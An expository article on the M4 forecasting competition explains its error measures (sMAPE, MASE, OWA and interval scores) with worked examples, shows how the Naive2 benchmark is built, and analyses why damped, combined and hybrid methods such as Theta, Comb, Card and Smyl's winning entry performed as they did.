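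A neural network can forecast the next 48 hours in several ways. A recursive network predicts the next hour, treats that prediction as an observation and repeats the process until it reaches hour 48, so early errors feed into later forecasts. A direct approach trains a separate model for each hour. A multi-step network produces all 48 values at once, but has no output for hour 49.

Wolff and colleagues instead make the horizon $h$ an input to the network:

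$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \theta_k(\text{history})\,\phi_k(h).$$

The network learns each $\phi_k$, a curve over the forecast horizon, from all the series. The weights $\theta_k$ depend on the history of the series being forecast. For the hotel, one curve might rise steadily and another might peak every 12 months, and the weights would set how much of each goes into the forecast. The network can then calculate any single step without calculating the others.

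On simulated series, Wolff and colleagues trained networks to forecast up to 12 steps ahead, then tested them on horizons of up to 24 steps. Their method had lower errors than the recursive method on all five types of series. Their M4 results cover only horizons included in training.

On M4 and three other collections, the new method was more accurate than multi-step forecasting in 40 of 64 combinations of network and data set, and the average improvement across all 64 was 2.6%. The largest gains came on M4's hourly data, where it cut the error by 49% for one type of network, a transformer, and by 38% for another, a convolutional network. However, the multi-step versions of both networks had been poor, and ARIMA still beat both networks after the improvement. An LSTM, a network that reads a series one observation at a time, beat ARIMA, but the new method improved on multi-step forecasting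 by only 5% for that network.

The two methods performed about equally well on the yearly series. Wolff and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with the forecast horizon, but multi-step forecasting did better with all four types of network on the daily data, which have a longer horizon than the yearly or quarterly data. The strong daily cycle in the hourly series may explain as much of the gain there as the 48-step horizon does.

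## How forecasts were scored

The OWA, M4's official score for point forecasts, combines two measures of error, sMAPE and MASE.

### Two ways to measure an error

An error of 50 guests is large for a small hotel and trivial for an airport, so errors need a common scale before anyone can average them. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome:

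$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}\frac{|y_t-\hat y_t|}{(|y_t|+|\hat y_t|)/2}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of observations in the history, $H$ is the number of steps to forecast, $y_t$ is the outcome, and $\hat y_t$ is the forecast.

The mean absolute scaled error, MASE, divides the average error by the average change within the history:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

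The denominator compares each observation with the one $m$ periods earlier, where $m$ is the seasonal period. That is the previous observation when $m$ is 1, and the same month a year earlier when $m$ is 12. Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed MASE in 2006, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*.

Suppose a yearly series has the history 100, 104, 110, 113, 120. A method forecasts 124 and 128 for the next two years, and the actual values are 126 and 130. The year-to-year changes in the history are 4, 6, 3 and 7, which average 5. Both forecasts are off by 2, so the MASE is 2/5 = 0.40. A naive forecast of 120 for both years is off by 6 and 10, which average 8, so its MASE is 8/5 = 1.60.

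The method's two sMAPE errors are 2/125 (1.60%) and 2/129 (1.55%), which average about 1.58%. The naive forecast's errors are 6/123 (4.88%) and 10/125 (8.00%), which average 6.44%.

Within the history, one-step naive forecasts of a non-seasonal series have a MASE of exactly 1 by definition. A naive forecast can have a higher MASE in the test period, such as 1.60, because most of the steps lie further ahead and are harder to forecast. A method with a MASE above 1 may therefore still have beaten the naive forecast.

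The organisers used these seasonal periods:

| Frequency | $m$ | The denominator compares each value with |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | The previous year |
| Quarterly | 4 | The same quarter a year earlier |
| Monthly | 12 | The same month a year earlier |
| Weekly | 1 | The previous week |
| Daily | 1 | The previous day |
| Hourly | 24 | The same hour a day earlier |

Setting $m$ to 1 for weekly and daily data is debatable, since weekly sales can follow a yearly pattern and daily sales a weekly one. Castle and colleagues used a cycle of 52 for weekly data in their own method and learned the official value of $m$ only after the contest. Nixtla, which makes open-source forecasting software, uses the contest's six periods in its M4 tools.

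### How Naive2 works

The file *R/benchmarks.R*, part of a software package for the R language, adapts the organisers' own code and shows how they built Naive2. For the hotel with 120 months of guest numbers, it works like this:

1. Check whether a seasonal pattern is possible. If $m$ is 1, the program skips the test and repeats the last value, so Naive2 is the plain naive forecast for yearly, weekly and daily series. It does the same if the history covers fewer than three full cycles, though every quarterly, monthly and hourly history in M4 is long enough.

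2. Test for seasonality. The program applies the $R$ test from the section on M4's data and treats the series as seasonal if $R$ exceeds about 2.71.

3. Estimate the seasonal factors. The program divides each month by a moving average that covers one full year around it. It then averages these ratios separately for January, February and so on, and rescales the twelve results so that their mean is 1. August might have a factor of 1.9, December 0.8 and January 0.6.

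4. Remove the pattern. The program divides each observation by its month's factor. The 800 guests of December 2015 become 1,000.

5. Repeat the last adjusted value, 1,000, for all 18 months.

6. Put the pattern back. The program multiplies each forecast by its month's factor, giving 600 guests for January 2016 and 1,900 for August. January 2017 is 600 again, because Naive2 has no trend.

The threshold of 2.71 is 1.645 squared. Forecasters call this a 90% test because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies between −1.645 and 1.645. With 120 observations and no correlation at shorter gaps, a 12-month correlation of 0.15 is enough to pass. If the squared correlations at shorter gaps add up to 2, the series needs a 12-month correlation of 0.34.

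The test ignores the sign of the correlation. Monthly data from a town that holds a large festival every second August could have a strongly negative 12-month correlation and still pass, although the pattern does not repeat every year.

The adjustment is multiplicative, so the August peak grows in proportion to the hotel's business. An additive adjustment would add the same number of guests every August. The organisers used the multiplicative form for every series that passed the test, including any whose seasonal swings stay the same size as the level rises.

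### From two errors to one score

The OWA, or overall weighted average, gives the two measures equal weight after dividing each by Naive2's result:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}}{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\overline{\text{MASE}}}{\overline{\text{MASE}}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right).$$

The bars stand for averages over all the series. The worked example has only one series, so its OWA is the mean of 1.58/6.44 and 0.40/1.60, or about 0.25. This means the method's errors are about a quarter of Naive2's. Real M4 scores are much closer to 1.

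With more than one series, the order of the steps matters. The organisers averaged the errors over all series first and divided by Naive2's average afterwards. Suppose the example had a second series, one that hardly moves, on which the method has a MASE of 0.30 and Naive2 a MASE of 0.10:

| | Method | Naive2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First series | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| Second series | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
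| Average | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

The official procedure gives a MASE ratio of 0.35/0.85, or 0.41, so the method looks far better than Naive2. Averaging the two separate ratios instead gives 1.63, which makes it look far worse. Calculating an OWA for each series and then averaging the results will not reproduce the published M4 scores.

The official order avoids infinite ratios for individual series, which can occur when an outcome equals the last value and Naive2's error is zero. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* shows many infinite values caused by this kind of division. Ordinary averages of ratios are also inconsistent. If one method has half the error of another on one series and twice the error on the next, the ratios average 1.25 whichever method is the reference, so each looks worse than the other.

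The geometric mean of the two ratios, which is the square root of their product, removes this inconsistency and gives 0.87 for the example in the table. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) mention a geometric mean of error ratios as a recommended alternative to MASE. The geometric mean would still fail on a series where Naive2 makes no error.

Published comparisons also depend on the reference method. Agathangelou and colleagues report percentage improvements over Comb, a benchmark that averages three forms of exponential smoothing. Comb is more accurate than Naive2, the reference for OWA, so an 8.6% improvement in their table does not correspond to an OWA of 0.914.

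### Which series count most

Every series has equal weight in the averages, so monthly data account for 48% of the weight and hourly data for 0.4%. A method can therefore do badly on hourly data with little effect on its overall score. Castle and colleagues calculated after the contest that their simple method THIMA.log had an hourly sMAPE of 18.41%, against 8.91% for their Card entry, and an hourly MASE about three times as high. Both methods had an OWA of 0.865, because THIMA.log was better on yearly data.

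The weights do not fully show how much each frequency affects the result, however, because some have much larger errors than others. The scores that Castle and colleagues report for Card allow a rough calculation:

| Frequency | Share of the series | Share of Card's average sMAPE | Share of Card's average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23% | 27% | 46% |
| Quarterly | 24% | 20% | 17% |
| Monthly | 48% | 51% | 27% |
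| Weekly | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Daily | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| Hourly | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Yearly series make up less than a quarter of the dataset but contribute almost half of the MASE total. If Card's errors had been 10% lower on all monthly series, its OWA would have fallen by about 4%. The same improvement on yearly series would have lowered it by about 3.6%, although there are fewer than half as many of them. An entrant with limited time therefore had good reason to work on yearly forecasts.

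The same forecasts can score well on sMAPE and poorly on MASE. On the daily series, Card had its lowest sMAPE and its highest MASE of any frequency. Most daily series move little, which keeps sMAPE low, but MASE divides errors up to 14 days ahead by the average change in a single day, which is smaller still.

A single disastrous forecast can also have a large effect on an average. In *Card forecasts for M4*, Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2020) describe many short yearly series for which a simple fitted model had a persistence above 1, so its forecasts would explode. They restrained their forecasts partly because M4 used mean errors instead of medians. An sMAPE cannot exceed 200%, so one series can add at most 0.002 percentage points to the overall average, but MASE has no upper limit. A single series with a MASE of 100,000 would add 1 to the average, which was about 1.6 for Card.

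### Biases in the two measures

Despite its name, sMAPE is not symmetric. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 110 has an error of 9.5% and a forecast of 90 has an error of 10.5%. The gap widens for larger errors. A forecast of 150 has an error of 40% and a forecast of 50 has an error of 67%. The forecast is part of the denominator, so a low forecast gives a higher percentage for the same absolute error.

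A forecaster can therefore improve the expected sMAPE by forecasting slightly high. For a series that varies randomly around a fixed mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, Castle and colleagues calculated that adding roughly $\sigma^2/\mu$ to the naive forecast gives the lowest sMAPE. For a hotel that averages 1,000 guests with a standard deviation of 200, that means adding 40 guests. The same calculation for MASE gives almost no adjustment. Most M4 series do not return to a fixed mean, so these figures indicate the direction of the bias in M4 better than its size.

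A percentage error also depends on where the scale has its zero. An error of 2 degrees is about 10% of a temperature of 20 °C but only 0.7% of the same temperature in kelvins. MASE would be the same in both cases. Because M4's series are anonymous, nobody can tell from the files which ones have a meaningful zero.

Another problem is that MASE can rise as a growing series gets longer, even when the percentage error stays the same. If a series starts at 100 and grows by 5% a year, the naive forecast for the next year always has an sMAPE of 4.9%, but its MASE is 1.35 after 13 observations, 2.33 after 41 and 5.04 after 101. MASE divides the error by the average of past yearly changes. The early changes, only a few units each, keep that average low while the current error grows with the level of the series.

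Castle and colleagues found the same effect in artificial yearly series with random shocks. They forecast six years ahead from histories of 28 and 250 observations, using only the last 40 observations of the longer ones. Their improved method had a similar sMAPE with the short and long histories (13.87% and 14.00%), but its MASE rose from 3.22 to 16.62. In M4, long and steadily growing series therefore influence the average MASE more than equally predictable short ones. Anyone who shortens the histories for an experiment has to decide whether to recalculate the MASE denominator.

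If a series rises by 5 every year, the naive forecast's one-step MASE stays at 1, but its sMAPE falls from about 5% when the level is 100 to 1% when it is 500.

MASE also fails if a series never changes from one seasonal cycle to the next, because the denominator is then zero. Castle and colleagues set the score to zero in such cases, which treats any forecast as perfect.

### Why the organisers used two measures

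Petropoulos and Makridakis list "statistically robust error measures" among the changes meant to answer criticism of the earlier contests. This may explain why the organisers added MASE, but not why they kept sMAPE or weighted the two equally. "Robust" also describes sMAPE, which has an upper limit, better than it describes an average of MASE values, which have no upper limit.

The organizers most likely kept sMAPE for continuity, since researchers had used it for years to compare methods on M3. Petropoulos mentions celebrating when M4 methods beat an M3 record, Theta's sMAPE of 13.85% on the monthly data. Using two measures also gives entrants less reason to exploit the bias of either one.

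Hyndman had rejected continuity with M3 as a reason to use sMAPE. In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, he saw little point in sMAPE beyond easy comparison with the published M3 results. Even that comparison did not require sMAPE, because the M3 forecasts were public and anyone could rescore them with another measure. He also pointed out that the literature contains several definitions of sMAPE, none of which reproduced the published M3 figures. The M4 organizers avoided this confusion by publishing their scoring code.

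Hyndman preferred MASE or the ordinary percentage error, MAPE, which divides by the outcome alone. MAPE is biased towards low forecasts, the opposite of sMAPE's bias. The International Institute of Forecasters says the forecaster Scott Armstrong observed this about forty years ago, and describes the versions of sMAPE as attempts to fix it. In simulations by Castle and colleagues, the two measures were about equally biased when the mean was five times the standard deviation. When the mean was twice the standard deviation, the best adjustment was to add 0.57 standard deviations for sMAPE and to subtract 1.64 for MAPE. MAPE would therefore have been a doubtful improvement for the more volatile series.

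Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, calls sMAPE "either unnecessary or dangerous" and advises against using it at all. Several of his objections concern sales counts with many zeros. For example, when an outcome is zero, sMAPE is 200% whatever the forecast. M4 has no zeros, so this does not affect its results, but it is a good reason not to copy M4's scoring for spare parts or slow-selling goods. MAPE is undefined when an outcome is zero, so the lack of zeros also removes sMAPE's main practical advantage over MAPE.

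Averaging the two measures can hide a disagreement between them. Castle and colleagues reversed the yearly M4 series in time and forecast the last six values. Theta was 19% worse than Naive2 by sMAPE and 18% better by MASE. Its OWA would have been about 1, which suggests that the two methods were equally accurate. The measures probably disagreed because most reversed series decline, and Theta extended some of the declines too far. THIMA.log, which mostly works with logarithms and so rarely produces forecasts near or below zero, was 19% better than Naive2 by both measures.

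The measures usually disagree less on more ordinary data, but the choice between them can still affect a comparison. On 10,000 artificial yearly series, M4's winning method and the improved version of Card had almost the same MAPE, at 13.87% and 13.86%, but the winner was 6% better by sMAPE and 7% better by MASE. Since MASE has little bias towards high forecasts, the asymmetry of sMAPE probably does not explain the whole lead.

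### How prediction intervals were scored

A prediction interval should contain the outcome about as often as promised, but it should also be narrow. The mean scaled interval score, MSIS, combines both aims. If $L_t$ and $U_t$ are the lower and upper limits, then

$$\text{MSIS} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}\left[(U_t-L_t)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L_t-y_t,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y_t-U_t,0)\right]}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

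The denominator is the same as in MASE. For 95% intervals, $\alpha$ is 0.05, so $2/\alpha$ is 40. The penalty for each interval is its width plus 40 times any distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

The hotel's interval for August 2016 runs from 1,600 to 2,250 guests. If 2,000 guests come, the unscaled score is the interval's width, 650. If 2,300 come, the outcome is 50 above the upper limit and the unscaled score is 650 + 40 × 50 = 2,650. Dividing by the average 12-month change of 100 guests gives scaled scores of 6.5 and 26.5. An upper limit of 2,300 would have given a scaled score of 7.0 in both cases.

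Because the penalty factor is 40, the best interval leaves 2.5% of outcomes on each side. Raising the upper limit by one guest always adds 1 to the score, but it also reduces the penalty by 40 whenever the outcome lies above the new limit. Raising the limit therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit.

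Doornik and colleagues nevertheless submitted 90% intervals, which had scored marginally better than 95% intervals in their tests on yearly data. After the deadline, they found that this was not true at the other frequencies. Castle and colleagues later replaced the 90% intervals with 95% intervals based on a different formula, which reduced their MSIS from 15.18 to 13.10. Because the formula and the level changed together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the change in level.

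The organisers also reported how far each method's coverage was from 95%, but did not use this for the ranking. Coverage alone would be easy to manipulate. A forecaster could reach exactly 95% by giving extremely wide intervals for 95 series out of 100 and intervals that always miss for the other five. MSIS would penalise both kinds of interval.

Both measures average over the whole horizon, so they don't show whether intervals have the right width at each step. Doornik and colleagues found that standard intervals for yearly data were too wide one year ahead and too narrow six years ahead. They made their own intervals widen faster with the horizon, aiming for good coverage at every step.

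## What the contest found about simple and combined methods

Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won M4 with an OWA of 0.821, meaning his errors were about 18% smaller than Naive2's. His method combines exponential smoothing with a neural network. Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues came second with FFORMA, which uses machine learning to weight several forecasts. Combinations of ordinary statistical methods finished third to sixth, all close behind FFORMA.

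| Place | Entry | Approach | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smyl | Smoothing joined to a neural network | 11.37 | 1.536 | 0.821 |
| 2 | Montero-Manso and colleagues | Combination with learned weights | 11.72 | 1.551 | 0.838 |
| 3 | Pawlikowski and colleagues | Combination | 11.85 | 1.547 | 0.841 |
| 4 | Jaganathan and Prakash | Combination | 11.70 | 1.571 | 0.842 |
| 5 | Fiorucci and Louzada | Combination | 11.84 | 1.554 | 0.843 |
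| 6 | Petropoulos and Svetunkov | Combination | 11.89 | 1.565 | 0.848 |
| 7 | Shaub | Combination | 12.02 | 1.595 | 0.860 |
| 8 | Legaki and Koutsouri | Theta on transformed data | 11.99 | 1.601 | 0.861 |
| 9 | Doornik, Castle and Hendry | Card | 11.92 | 1.627 | 0.865 |
| – | Theta | Benchmark | 12.31 | 1.696 | 0.897 |
| – | Comb | Benchmark | 12.56 | 1.663 | 0.898 |
| – | Simple exponential smoothing | Benchmark | 13.09 | 1.885 | 0.975 |
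| – | Naive2 | Benchmark | 13.56 | 1.912 | 1.000 |

Petropoulos and Makridakis report that the winner improved on Naive2 by 19.3%. They divided the difference in sMAPE by the winner's error. Dividing by Naive2's error, as most readers would expect, gives 16%.

In their first results paper, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos reported that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2.

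Combinations made up 12 of the top 17 methods, which would mean little if nearly every entry were a combination. Nikolopoulos and colleagues find 15 combinations in the top 25. If both counts use the same ranking, only 3 of the 8 methods in places 18 to 25 were combinations, so combinations did cluster near the top.

The organisers also concluded that complex methods now beat simple ones, which reverses the lesson of the earlier contests. This is true of the top two methods, but they take much longer to run. The software company SAS reports that, on standard hardware, the naive method forecast all 100,000 series in 12 seconds, while the top two took 6 days and 32 days. Legaki and Koutsouri's version of Theta, which placed eighth, took 25 minutes and achieved about half of the winner's improvement over Comb. A large retailer may have only a few hours each night to forecast 100,000 to 150,000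 products, according to Nikolopoulos and colleagues, so for many users the eighth-placed method is more useful.

### Which differences could be chance

The organisers tested the ranking using multiple comparisons with the best, a procedure that ranks the methods on each series, averages each method's ranks, and checks whether chance could explain the gaps between the averages. Petropoulos and Makridakis report that the test could not distinguish between the first five entries in the table.

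The sixth entry fell outside this group, although its OWA was only 0.005 behind the fifth. The test did not separate the winner from FFORMA, even though the winner led by 0.017, more than the gap between second and sixth place. This is probably because the test compares ranks, which ignore the size of an error. A method that loses narrowly on most series and wins by a wide margin on a few can have a good OWA and a mediocre average rank.

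A test like this also overstates how much evidence the series provide. Löning and Király (2020), who repeated much of the M4 study with their own software in *Forecasting with sktime*, warn that nobody can plausibly treat the series as independent. Castle and colleagues had already seen rankings change with the forecast origin, so even a statistically significant difference might not hold in another period.

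The winner's lead also depends on which series are scored. On all 48,000 monthly series, Smyl had an OWA of 0.836 and FFORMA 0.858. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) reports the reverse order, with 0.831 for FFORMA and 0.848 for Smyl. It appears to use a smaller set of monthly series, since its errors are far below the official ones.

*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) applies a measure from finance to the monthly entries, treating gains over Naive2 like an investor's returns. Judged by MASE, Smyl's method had the best average gain relative to how much its gains varied. But even the best methods rarely achieved an improvement that no other entry matched.

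### Theta and Comb

Theta, the star of M3, fits a straight line through the history, halves the slope, and adds this to an exponentially smoothed level. With $\ell_T$ for the level at the end of the history and $\hat\tau$ for the slope of the line, the forecast $h$ steps ahead is

$$\hat y_{T+h} = \ell_T + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat\tau h.$$

Suppose a firm's yearly sales have grown by 5 units a year and now stand at 160. For six years ahead, the naive forecast is 160, extending the full trend gives 190, and Theta gives 175.

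Castle and colleagues built THIMA to find out which part of Theta makes it accurate. They replaced the fitted slope with the average change per step, halved it, started the forecast from the last observation, and added a small correction for the latest forecast error. With a rule for when to take logarithms, this version beat standard Theta on low-frequency data. The halved trend and a starting point near the last observation therefore seem to explain most of Theta's success, while the exact form of smoothing matters much less.

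Legaki and Koutsouri improved Theta in another way. They applied a Box-Cox transformation, which can leave the data unchanged, take logarithms, or do something in between, and they used each series' own data to choose the setting. Castle and colleagues found that the best setting was usually at one end of this range or the other, so simply choosing between logarithms and the original values works nearly as well.

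The three kinds of exponential smoothing in Comb differ in how they treat the trend. Simple smoothing ignores it, Holt's method continues the latest trend indefinitely, and damped smoothing lets it fade. Agathangelou and colleagues point out that Holt's method tends to forecast too high, especially at long horizons, which is why forecasters introduced damping.

If the hotel from the earlier sections has a seasonally adjusted level of 1,000 guests, rising by 10 a month, simple smoothing forecasts 1,000 guests for 18 months ahead and Holt's method forecasts 1,180. If the monthly increase shrinks by a tenth at every step, starting with the first, damped smoothing gives about 1,076. Comb's forecast is the average of these three forecasts, about 1,085. It includes a little under half of the full trend, so it is close to Theta's forecast, though calculated differently.

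### Why damping and averaging reduce error

A trend estimated from a short history is partly noise, and extrapolation multiplies that noise by the number of steps. Let the true growth per step be $g$, let the standard error of its estimate be $s$, and suppose the forecaster uses only a fraction $k$ of the estimate. The expected squared error in the growth rate is then

$$(1-k)^2 g^2 + k^2 s^2,$$

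which is smallest when $k = g^2/(g^2+s^2)$. A forecaster who trusts the estimate completely sets $k$ to 1, which is right only if the estimate contains no noise. Halving is best when the noise is as large as the growth itself.

In Castle and colleagues' artificial yearly series, growth is typically 3% and ordinary shocks are 6%. A 28-year history has 27 yearly changes, so the estimated trend has a standard error of about 1.2%. The best fraction of that trend to keep is about 0.87, so halving it is too cautious here. In the simulations, THIMA.log, which halves the trend, had an sMAPE of 14.40%, compared with 13.87% for the improved Card, which relies on halving for only part of its forecast. When they raised typical growth to 5%, the gap widened, with sMAPEs of 16.60% for THIMA.log and 14.69% for Card. At 1% growth, the two were nearly equal, at 13.01% and 12.96%.

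Real trends can also stop or reverse after the forecast origin. The formula leaves out this reason to damp more heavily. If the firm's sales are equally likely to end up anywhere between 160 and 190, the full trend forecast of 190 is off by 15 on average and Theta's forecast of 175 by 7.5.

Averaging forecasts works because different methods make partly different mistakes. If two methods forecast 1,800 and 2,100 guests for August and 1,900 come, their errors are 100 and 200, but the average forecast of 1,950 is off by only 50. If both forecasts had been too high, the average would have been less accurate than the better forecast, but its error would have been no larger than the average of their two errors.

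If $n$ unbiased forecasts have errors of the same typical size $\sigma$, and each pair of errors has correlation $r$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}.$$

Averaging four forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.92σ, an improvement of 8%. If the correlation is 1, averaging gives no improvement. Adding a fifth or sixth method that resembles the others therefore makes almost no difference, and adding a bad one can make the forecast worse. Castle and colleagues recommend averaging over "non-poisonous" methods and suspect that a few well-chosen ones work better than a great many.

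### The leading combinations

Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020) describe the simplest entry near the top in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*. They ran four existing programs on every series and took the median of the four forecasts at each step, which discards the highest and lowest and averages the other two.

The four programs were automatic exponential smoothing, automatic ARIMA, a version of Theta that adjusts to each series, and complex exponential smoothing, which can produce curved trends without first determining whether a trend exists. The table shows how much higher each program's sMAPE was than the combination's.

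| Frequency | Exponential smoothing | Complex smoothing | ARIMA | Theta version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 12.3% | 10.8% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| Quarterly | 5.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Monthly | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Weekly | 5.5% | 21.4% | 0.7% | 14.6% |
| Daily | 4.5% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Hourly | 10.5% | 124.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| All series | 7.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 2.6% |

The four programs' errors averaged about 6% higher than the combination's. In the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.85, so the programs made much the same mistakes but still differed enough for combining them to improve accuracy. A single program was more accurate than the combination in only two cases, both measured by MASE. Theta was 0.2% better on yearly data, and ARIMA was 3.9% better on hourly data.

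Combining the forecasts by mean instead of median made little difference on most of M4. The mean's sMAPE was 0.3% higher overall and slightly lower on monthly data. On hourly data it was 16% higher, because complex smoothing failed badly there and its forecasts distorted the mean. The median protects against one such failure and loses little accuracy elsewhere. For a monthly series with 120 observations, like the hotel's, the whole procedure took about 4.5 seconds on a laptop, most of it spent on ARIMA.

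The other leading combinations weighted methods by their past performance, using cross-validation. The program withholds the end of the published history and gives more weight to the methods that predict it best. If three methods had errors of 8%, 10% and 12% on the hotel's withheld months, one simple rule would set weights inversely proportional to the errors, at about 41%, 32% and 27%.

Pawlikowski and colleagues weighted methods in this way, with a different pool for each frequency. Fiorucci and Louzada did the same with only Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, and tested them from several forecast origins. Jaganathan and Prakash mostly used past performance to include or exclude methods, and at some frequencies took the median of a fixed pool.

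These refinements improved accuracy only slightly. Pawlikowski and colleagues' OWA was 0.8% lower than the plain four-program median's, and Fiorucci and Louzada's was 0.6% lower. Weights estimated from one short withheld stretch are noisy for the same reason that trends are. After the contest, Petropoulos took the median of the top six entries' forecasts. This median had a significantly better average rank than any single entry, but it only matched the six on the official accuracy measures.

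ARIMA scored better in M4 than the damped and automatic exponential smoothing benchmarks, and it was a useful part of at least two of the top six entries. Petropoulos and Makridakis cite with approval the view of Michael Gilliland of SAS that M4 should mark the end of ARIMA, but these results do not support it very well. Computing time is a better argument against ARIMA, which needed 3,031 minutes for the 100,000 series, while Theta needed 12.7.

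### How Card works

Card, the ninth-placed entry by Doornik, Castle and Hendry, applies averaging and damping in a more elaborate way. For M4 it always works with logarithms, and it produces each forecast in three stages:

1. Make two forecasts. The first, Delta, uses the average growth rate after removing the largest changes, and damps the result. The second, Rho, fits a simple autoregression, which predicts each value from earlier ones, and sometimes switches to growth rates with a damped average.

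2. Average Delta and Rho with equal weights.

3. Calibrate. The program adds the averaged forecasts to the history as if they had already happened, and fits a richer autoregressive model to the whole stretch. The hotel's 120 months become 138, and the fitted values for the last 18 become the final forecast.

The third stage is meant to impose a better seasonal pattern on a forecast whose level and trend are already reasonable. It looks circular because the program learns from its own forecasts. The richer model's forecasts might explode if it had to extrapolate from a short history, but here it never has to go beyond the 138 months.

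In Castle and colleagues' tests on M4 data, the average of the Delta and Rho forecasts matched the better of the two on yearly, weekly and hourly series, and clearly beat both on quarterly and monthly series. Calibration then made little difference to yearly and daily forecasts, which this method treats as non-seasonal. It helped slightly with quarterly and monthly data and a great deal with weekly and hourly data.

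### Different winners at different frequencies

Card came first on the hourly series because it handles complicated seasonal patterns well. Castle and colleagues forecast these series in a couple of seconds with an improved version of Card, while Smyl's program took three days on an eight-core computer.

Forecast Pro, a commercial program entered by its makers Darin and Stellwagen, won on the weekly series. They chose a performance measure that matched M4's scoring, then reviewed the automatic forecasts and revised those that looked inadequate. Their win therefore partly reflects human checking, which was feasible for 359 weekly series but would have been impractical for the 48,000 monthly ones.

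Löning and Király list OWA by frequency for several methods. The Comb and Theta figures come from their own re-run.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.851 | 1.046 | 0.440 |
| FFORMA | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.796 | 1.019 | 0.484 |
| Legaki and Koutsouri's Theta | 0.776 | 0.893 | 0.904 | 0.964 | 0.996 | 1.009 |
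| Comb | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.982 | 1.506 |
| Best pure machine-learning entry | 0.859 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.996 | 1.071 | 0.634 |

The overall totals are averages of the six columns, weighted by the number of series in each. The winner's total is 0.833 by this method, but the official figure is 0.821 because the organisers averaged errors before taking ratios.

Izaskun Mallona (2026), in *M4 forecasting competition*, re-ranked the methods with equal weight on each of the six frequencies. Pawlikowski and colleagues came first, FFORMA second and Smyl third, and Card rose to fourth. Leaving out only the hourly data moved at least one method by 13 places. Equal weights are hard to defend because they make one hourly series count as much as 116 monthly ones, but the re-ranking shows that Smyl owed his M4 win to his results on yearly, quarterly and monthly data.

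On daily data, the winner and FFORMA both did worse than Naive2, which for these series repeats the last value, and Comb was less than 2% better than Naive2. If a series is close to a random walk, where each change is unrelated to earlier ones, the last value is the best forecast and anything a method adds is noise. For example, using $T$ observations to estimate a trend that does not exist raises the variance of the error $h$ steps ahead by a fraction of about $h/T$. At the last step of the forecast, that is 15% for the shortest daily series but under 1% for a series with 2,000 observations.

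Castle and colleagues suggest that the daily data are largely financial, which could explain the random-walk behaviour, since traders quickly remove any predictable pattern in a price. But only 37% of the daily series are officially labelled finance, and 35% are labelled micro. Either many of the micro series are also prices, which would explain their suspiciously small errors, or random-walk behaviour is common among M4's daily series for some other reason.

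The University of Tartu team that came second on daily data combined five statistical models and also used the high correlations between some of the daily series.

### Prediction intervals

Smyl and Montero-Manso's team also submitted the two best sets of prediction intervals. In the official results, their 95% intervals contained about 94.8% and 96.0% of the outcomes. The naive benchmark's intervals contained about 86%, so outcomes fell outside them nearly three times as often as the intended 5%. Most other entries' intervals were also too narrow.

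Card came third with intervals designed for 90% coverage. Its overall coverage was within one percentage point of that target, but its hourly coverage was off by 4.8 points, compared with 0.4 for monthly data.

Intervals tend to be too narrow because the usual formulas assume that the model is correct and that shocks follow a normal distribution. Castle and colleagues checked the assumption of normality with more than 600,000 yearly residuals, the differences between the data and their fitted model. The normal curve matched the middle of the distribution well, but extreme residuals were more common than under a normal distribution. Their later intervals add a margin for this and for uncertainty about the model's parameters.

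Combining helps with intervals too. Petropoulos and Svetunkov took the median of their four programs' upper limits and the median of their lower limits, and placed sixth. Grushka-Cockayne and Jose, who re-examined the submitted intervals for the journal's special issue, concluded that combining different entrants' intervals improved on the individual submissions.

### The verdict on machine learning

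Makridakis set up M4 partly to test a journal editor's claim that newer machine-learning models had overtaken statistical ones. The six pure machine-learning entries did badly enough to suggest that the editor was wrong, at least about data like these. But six entries are few, and people who were good at machine learning had little reason to enter a contest run by forecasters. By SAS's count, only eight of the 49 entries used machine learning at all, and two of those came first and second.

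The best pure machine-learning entry, a convolutional neural network by a competitor named Trotta, lost to Comb overall. But it beat Löning and Király's re-run of Comb on yearly data, 0.859 to 0.886, and by a much larger margin on hourly data. Comb's hourly score is worse than Naive2's, probably because Holt's method continues a passing trend for 48 steps.

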